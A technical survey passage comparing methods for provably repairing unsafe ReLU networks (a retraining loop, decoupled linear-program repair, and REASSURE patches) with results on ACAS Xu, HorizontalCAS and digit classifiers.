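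Some controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network acts in a simulator and training increases the rewards it collects. This training has no list of correct outputs, and the nearest safe output might be a poor control signal. For these networks, Yang and colleagues start training episodes from the corners of the unsafe region and penalize unsafe outputs. The learning algorithm then has to find actions that avoid the penalty and still earn the usual reward.

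All 15 runs of this variant on the rocket-landing controller produced a network that passed verification, after two to six rounds. The shortest run took 302.0 seconds according to the paper's results table, but 332.7 according to its text. Repairing the network for one safety property sometimes made it violate the other, so each round has to recheck both.

Of the 45 HorizontalCAS networks, 11 were unsafe, and the ordinary version of the loop repaired all of them in 2 to 14 rounds. The repairs took between 7.9 and 1,086 seconds. Accuracy changed by −0.31 to +2.25 percentage points, so the repairs did little harm to the networks' normal behaviour and sometimes improved it.

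Reachability analysis took a total of only 128 seconds for all 11 networks, so at least 88% of the time in the longest repair must have gone to other work, presumably training. For networks this small, a faster set representation would hardly shorten the slowest repairs. Reachability analysis would take a larger share of the time for ACAS Xu, where computing the pieces of one network can take many minutes and the loop repeats this in every round.

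*Veritex* implements the whole procedure. It reads networks in ONNX, a common exchange format, or PyTorch, and properties in VNN-LIB, a standard format for verification problems. If the user turns on the repair option, it returns a safe network in ONNX or PyTorch.

### Changing the functions without moving the regions

Retraining is unpredictable partly because each weight helps determine both the affine function on a piece and where the piece ends. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these two roles by giving the network two copies of its weights. The activation copy runs as usual and determines which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output using the activation copy's on/off pattern. The copies start out identical, so this decoupled network initially computes the same function as the original.

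A repair changes one layer of the value copy and leaves the activation copy unchanged, so the pieces stay where they were. For a network with one hidden layer, the output without biases is W₂DW₁x, where D is the diagonal matrix of on/off decisions. With D fixed, the output is a linear function of the entries of W₁. The same is true of the weights of any single layer in a deeper network.

This turns repair into a linear program whose variables are the changes to the chosen layer's weights. The constraints require the new output to be safe at each corner of each piece, and the objective is to minimise the total or the largest change in the weights. Since the network is still affine on every piece, a piece is now safe if all its corners are, provided that the safe outputs form a convex polytope. If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer's value weights can repair the network.

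To repair the first layer of the two-neuron example, the linear program must bring y₁ down to 1.5 or less at every corner. A linear program can't impose a strict inequality, so a real repair would use a slightly lower bound. On the piece with only h₁ on, y₁ is 2 at (1, 1), so the first neuron's two weights must fall by 0.5 in total. The corner (1, −1) requires an equal change to the second neuron's weights, so the smallest possible total change is 1.

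Multiplying all four weights by 0.75 achieves it, as does lowering only the two weights on x₁ from 1 to 0.5. But with the second solution, y₁ equals x₁ on the piece with both neurons on and 0.5x₁ + x₂ on the piece with only h₁ on. These give 1 and 1.5 at (1, 1), where the two pieces meet, so the repaired network is no longer continuous. The linear program doesn't prevent this, so it has to list a shared corner once for every piece that contains it.

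"Smallest" here refers to the weights. Both solutions change y₁ on most of the square, although only 14.1% of the square was unsafe.

### Results on slices of ACAS Xu

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉, which violates property 8. They repaired the network on ten randomly chosen planes through the five-dimensional input space rather than for the full property. Their tools for finding linear regions, one of which became SyReNN, only handle two dimensions on networks of this size.

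Property 8 allows either of two advisories, so the safe outputs do not form a convex set. The repair therefore required, at each corner, whichever of the two the original network had preferred. This requirement is stricter than the property, so the linear program could have no solution even when a repair exists. Only changes to the last layer worked, and the linear program had no solution for any other layer.

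The repair took 21.2 seconds and guaranteed the property at every point of the ten planes. In tests on other inputs, the repaired network was correct on 5,176 of the 5,466 that had violated the property and on all 5,466 that had satisfied it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a sample of corrected inputs, left 216 violations, compared with 290 after the repair. But it made the network wrong on 650 inputs that had been correct, and it ran for 78 minutes without fitting even its own training sample.

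The 290 remaining errors show that the repaired network still violates property 8. The proof covers ten planes, and a plane takes up no volume in five dimensions.

Another test used line segments that each joined a picture of a handwritten digit to a foggy version of it. The repair had to give the right digit for every amount of fog in between. The 100 segments had 16,024 corners. Repairing the second layer raised accuracy on 10,000 foggy pictures from 19.5% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on clear pictures by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings reached 79.5% on the foggy pictures and lost 3.2 points on clear ones, but with less suitable settings it lost 31.4 points on clear ones. The linear program has no such settings to tune, and only its result is guaranteed for the whole segment.

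The two-dimensional limit comes from the search for regions rather than the linear program. Face lattices and the facet-vertex incidence matrix already provide pieces and corners in five dimensions. To give a guarantee on the full input set, the program would need the corners of every piece, including the safe ones, because changing a layer affects them all. A five-dimensional polytope has at least six corners, so N₁,₁, with its 39,810 pieces on property 1, would need at least 238,860 entries. This is not far above the roughly 150,000 that Sotoudeh and Thakur handled in under 30 seconds. The network with the most pieces would need at least 7.8 million.

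### Patching one region at a time

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a method that keeps the original network and adds a small patch network to its output. The patch is active on one linear region and fades to zero just outside it.

For each region that contains a violation, the method uses a linear program to find an affine correction p(x) that makes the output safe everywhere in the region and keeps the largest value of p there as small as possible. Such a correction always exists, because p could cancel the region's function and replace it with any constant safe output.

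Requiring safety at every corner would again mean listing the corners, so the method uses linear programming duality instead. The largest value of cᵀx over a region Ax ≤ b equals the smallest value of bᵀq over all q ≥ 0 with Aᵀq = c. The program can therefore include q as extra variables and describe the region using only the inequalities Ax ≤ b.

To confine the correction to the region, the patch uses the function

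g(s) = ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs).

This is 1 when s is at least zero, 0 when s is at most −1/γ, and a straight slope in between. For each inequality aᵀx ≤ b of the region, the patch computes g(b − aᵀx). If the region has k inequalities, it adds up the k results and forms

G = ReLU(sum − k + 1).

G is 1 on the region and 0 at any point that breaks some inequality by 1/γ or more. The patch itself is

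ReLU(p + KG − K) − ReLU(−p + KG − K),

where K is at least as large as p ever gets in the input set. When G is 1, this equals p. When G is 0, both terms are zero. Everything is built from ReLUs, so the repaired network stays continuous and piecewise linear.

The worked example in the paper contains a mistake. The network computes

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

for inputs between 0 and 1, and safe outputs lie between 0 and 2. With both neurons on, y rises to 3 at (1, 1). The printed correction, −½x₁ − ½x₂, brings this down to 2. But at (0.2, 0.4), another corner of the same region, it changes the output from 0 to −0.3, which is unsafe. Subtracting a third of y fixes both corners with a correction of the same maximum size, 1. The mistake is in the example and not in the linear program, which would have rejected the printed correction.

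### What a patch guarantees

Fu and Li prove that, if γ is large enough, regions that don't touch the patched region keep exactly the same outputs. Outputs in neighbouring regions change near the shared boundary, but a neighbour that satisfied the property still satisfies it. The guarantee covers only the property under repair, so a patch could still break a different property, on the patched region or beside it, unless the linear program includes that property too.

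The paper doesn't specify how large γ has to be, and leaves finding a lower bound to future work. A user can choose a large value, but has to check the patched network to be certain that the guarantees apply. The whole correction disappears within a distance of about 1/γ, so a large γ also makes the output change very steeply there.

The method can work with many inputs because it never lists corners. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, Fu and Li repaired up to 100 misclassified test images together with the linear regions around them. Accuracy on the test set rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0% after 10, 20, 50 and 100 repairs. The test set has 10,000 images, so the repaired images alone account for these gains. To the precision of these figures, the patches had no effect on other images. In 784 dimensions, a linear region around one image probably contains no other image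 from the test set.

With the foggy digits, by contrast, changing a whole layer corrected thousands of pictures not used in the repair. A local patch suits a known unsafe region with exact boundaries, but it is a poor way to correct a general weakness from a few examples.

### Side effects compared

Fu and Li compared the two methods on a HorizontalCAS network with three inputs, 125 ReLUs and an original accuracy of 97.9%. The property requires "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, and 87 linear regions violated it. To measure side effects, they took 79 regions that satisfied the mirror-image property, with the intruder on the right, and counted how many no longer satisfied it after a repair.

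| Regions repaired | Patches: accuracy | Regions broken | Decoupled, first hidden layer: accuracy | Regions broken | Decoupled, last layer: accuracy | Regions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 0% | 89.6% | 4% | 71.4% | 16% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 0% | 83.1% | 8% | 70.5% | 66% |
| 50 | 98.1% | 0% | 83.8% | 8% | 70.5% | 66% |
| 87 | 97.8% | 0% | 85.6% | 0% | 70.5% | 66% |

Both methods repaired every region they were given. The patches took 1.0 to 2.5 seconds. The decoupled repairs of the first hidden layer took 3.0 to 26.0 seconds, and listing corners took up nearly all of that time.

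The zeros for the patches are expected because the mirror-image regions are far from any patch, so a local change can't affect them. These zeros confirm that the patches are local but don't test the claim about neighbouring regions.

The decoupled network's poor results may be partly due to the regions used to repair it. Fu and Li describe giving it the regions that violated the property. Sotoudeh and Thakur's planes also contained many inputs that were already correct, and the linear program had to keep them correct. Their repair of the last layer broke none of the 5,466 inputs they tested. Adding safe regions to the program would probably reduce the damage, but it would also add constraints and might leave the program with no solution.

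A drawback of patches is that they enlarge the network. In this test, each patched region added 66 parameters on average to a network of about 3,000, so repairing all 87 regions added about 5,700. Decoupling adds about 3,000 however many regions it repairs. The difference could be much larger on ACAS Xu. Even at 66 parameters each, patching the 80,621 unsafe pieces that StarV found for property 2 on N₁,₆ would add 5.3 million parameters to a network of 13,350. Each patch also adds ReLUs, which makes the repaired network harder to verify.

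For large image networks, Fu and Li attach the patch to a later layer, where there are fewer dimensions. The repair is then local in the space of features that layer receives, but no longer in the input space. On an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, patches for up to 50 misclassified images lowered accuracy from 83.1% to between 81.3% and 82.5%. With the decoupled repair, accuracy fell to 68.9% after 50 images.

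Property 2 of ACAS Xu would be awkward for both methods because its safe set, a union of half-spaces with one for each of the other four advisories, is not convex. Someone has to choose in advance which score should win at each piece or corner. The retraining loop chooses automatically by aiming for the nearest boundary, but its argument about corners fails when the safe set is not convex.

### Later repair methods

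In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) present APRNN, a tool that needs neither the second copy of the weights nor the patch. It can change several layers of the original network and still runs in polynomial time. They report that it is faster, scales further and generalises better than the decoupled method and REASSURE on digit, photograph and ACAS Xu networks. Because the architecture stays the same, the repaired network runs on the same software and can go straight back into an ordinary verifier.

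The number of regions remains the main obstacle to region-by-region repair. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) criticizes REASSURE for this, because the input set of one property can contain a great many activation patterns when there are many inputs. Its method, PatchPro, also adds patches, but uses formal verification to repair a property over its input set without fixing each pattern separately.

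*PRUNE* (2025) applies patches to unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen data from a trained network. It sorts repair methods into retraining, weight changes and patches, and argues that retraining is hard to prove reliable. This objection applies to retraining alone, but not to Yang and colleagues' loop, which runs exact verification repeatedly and so works only on networks small enough for each run to finish.
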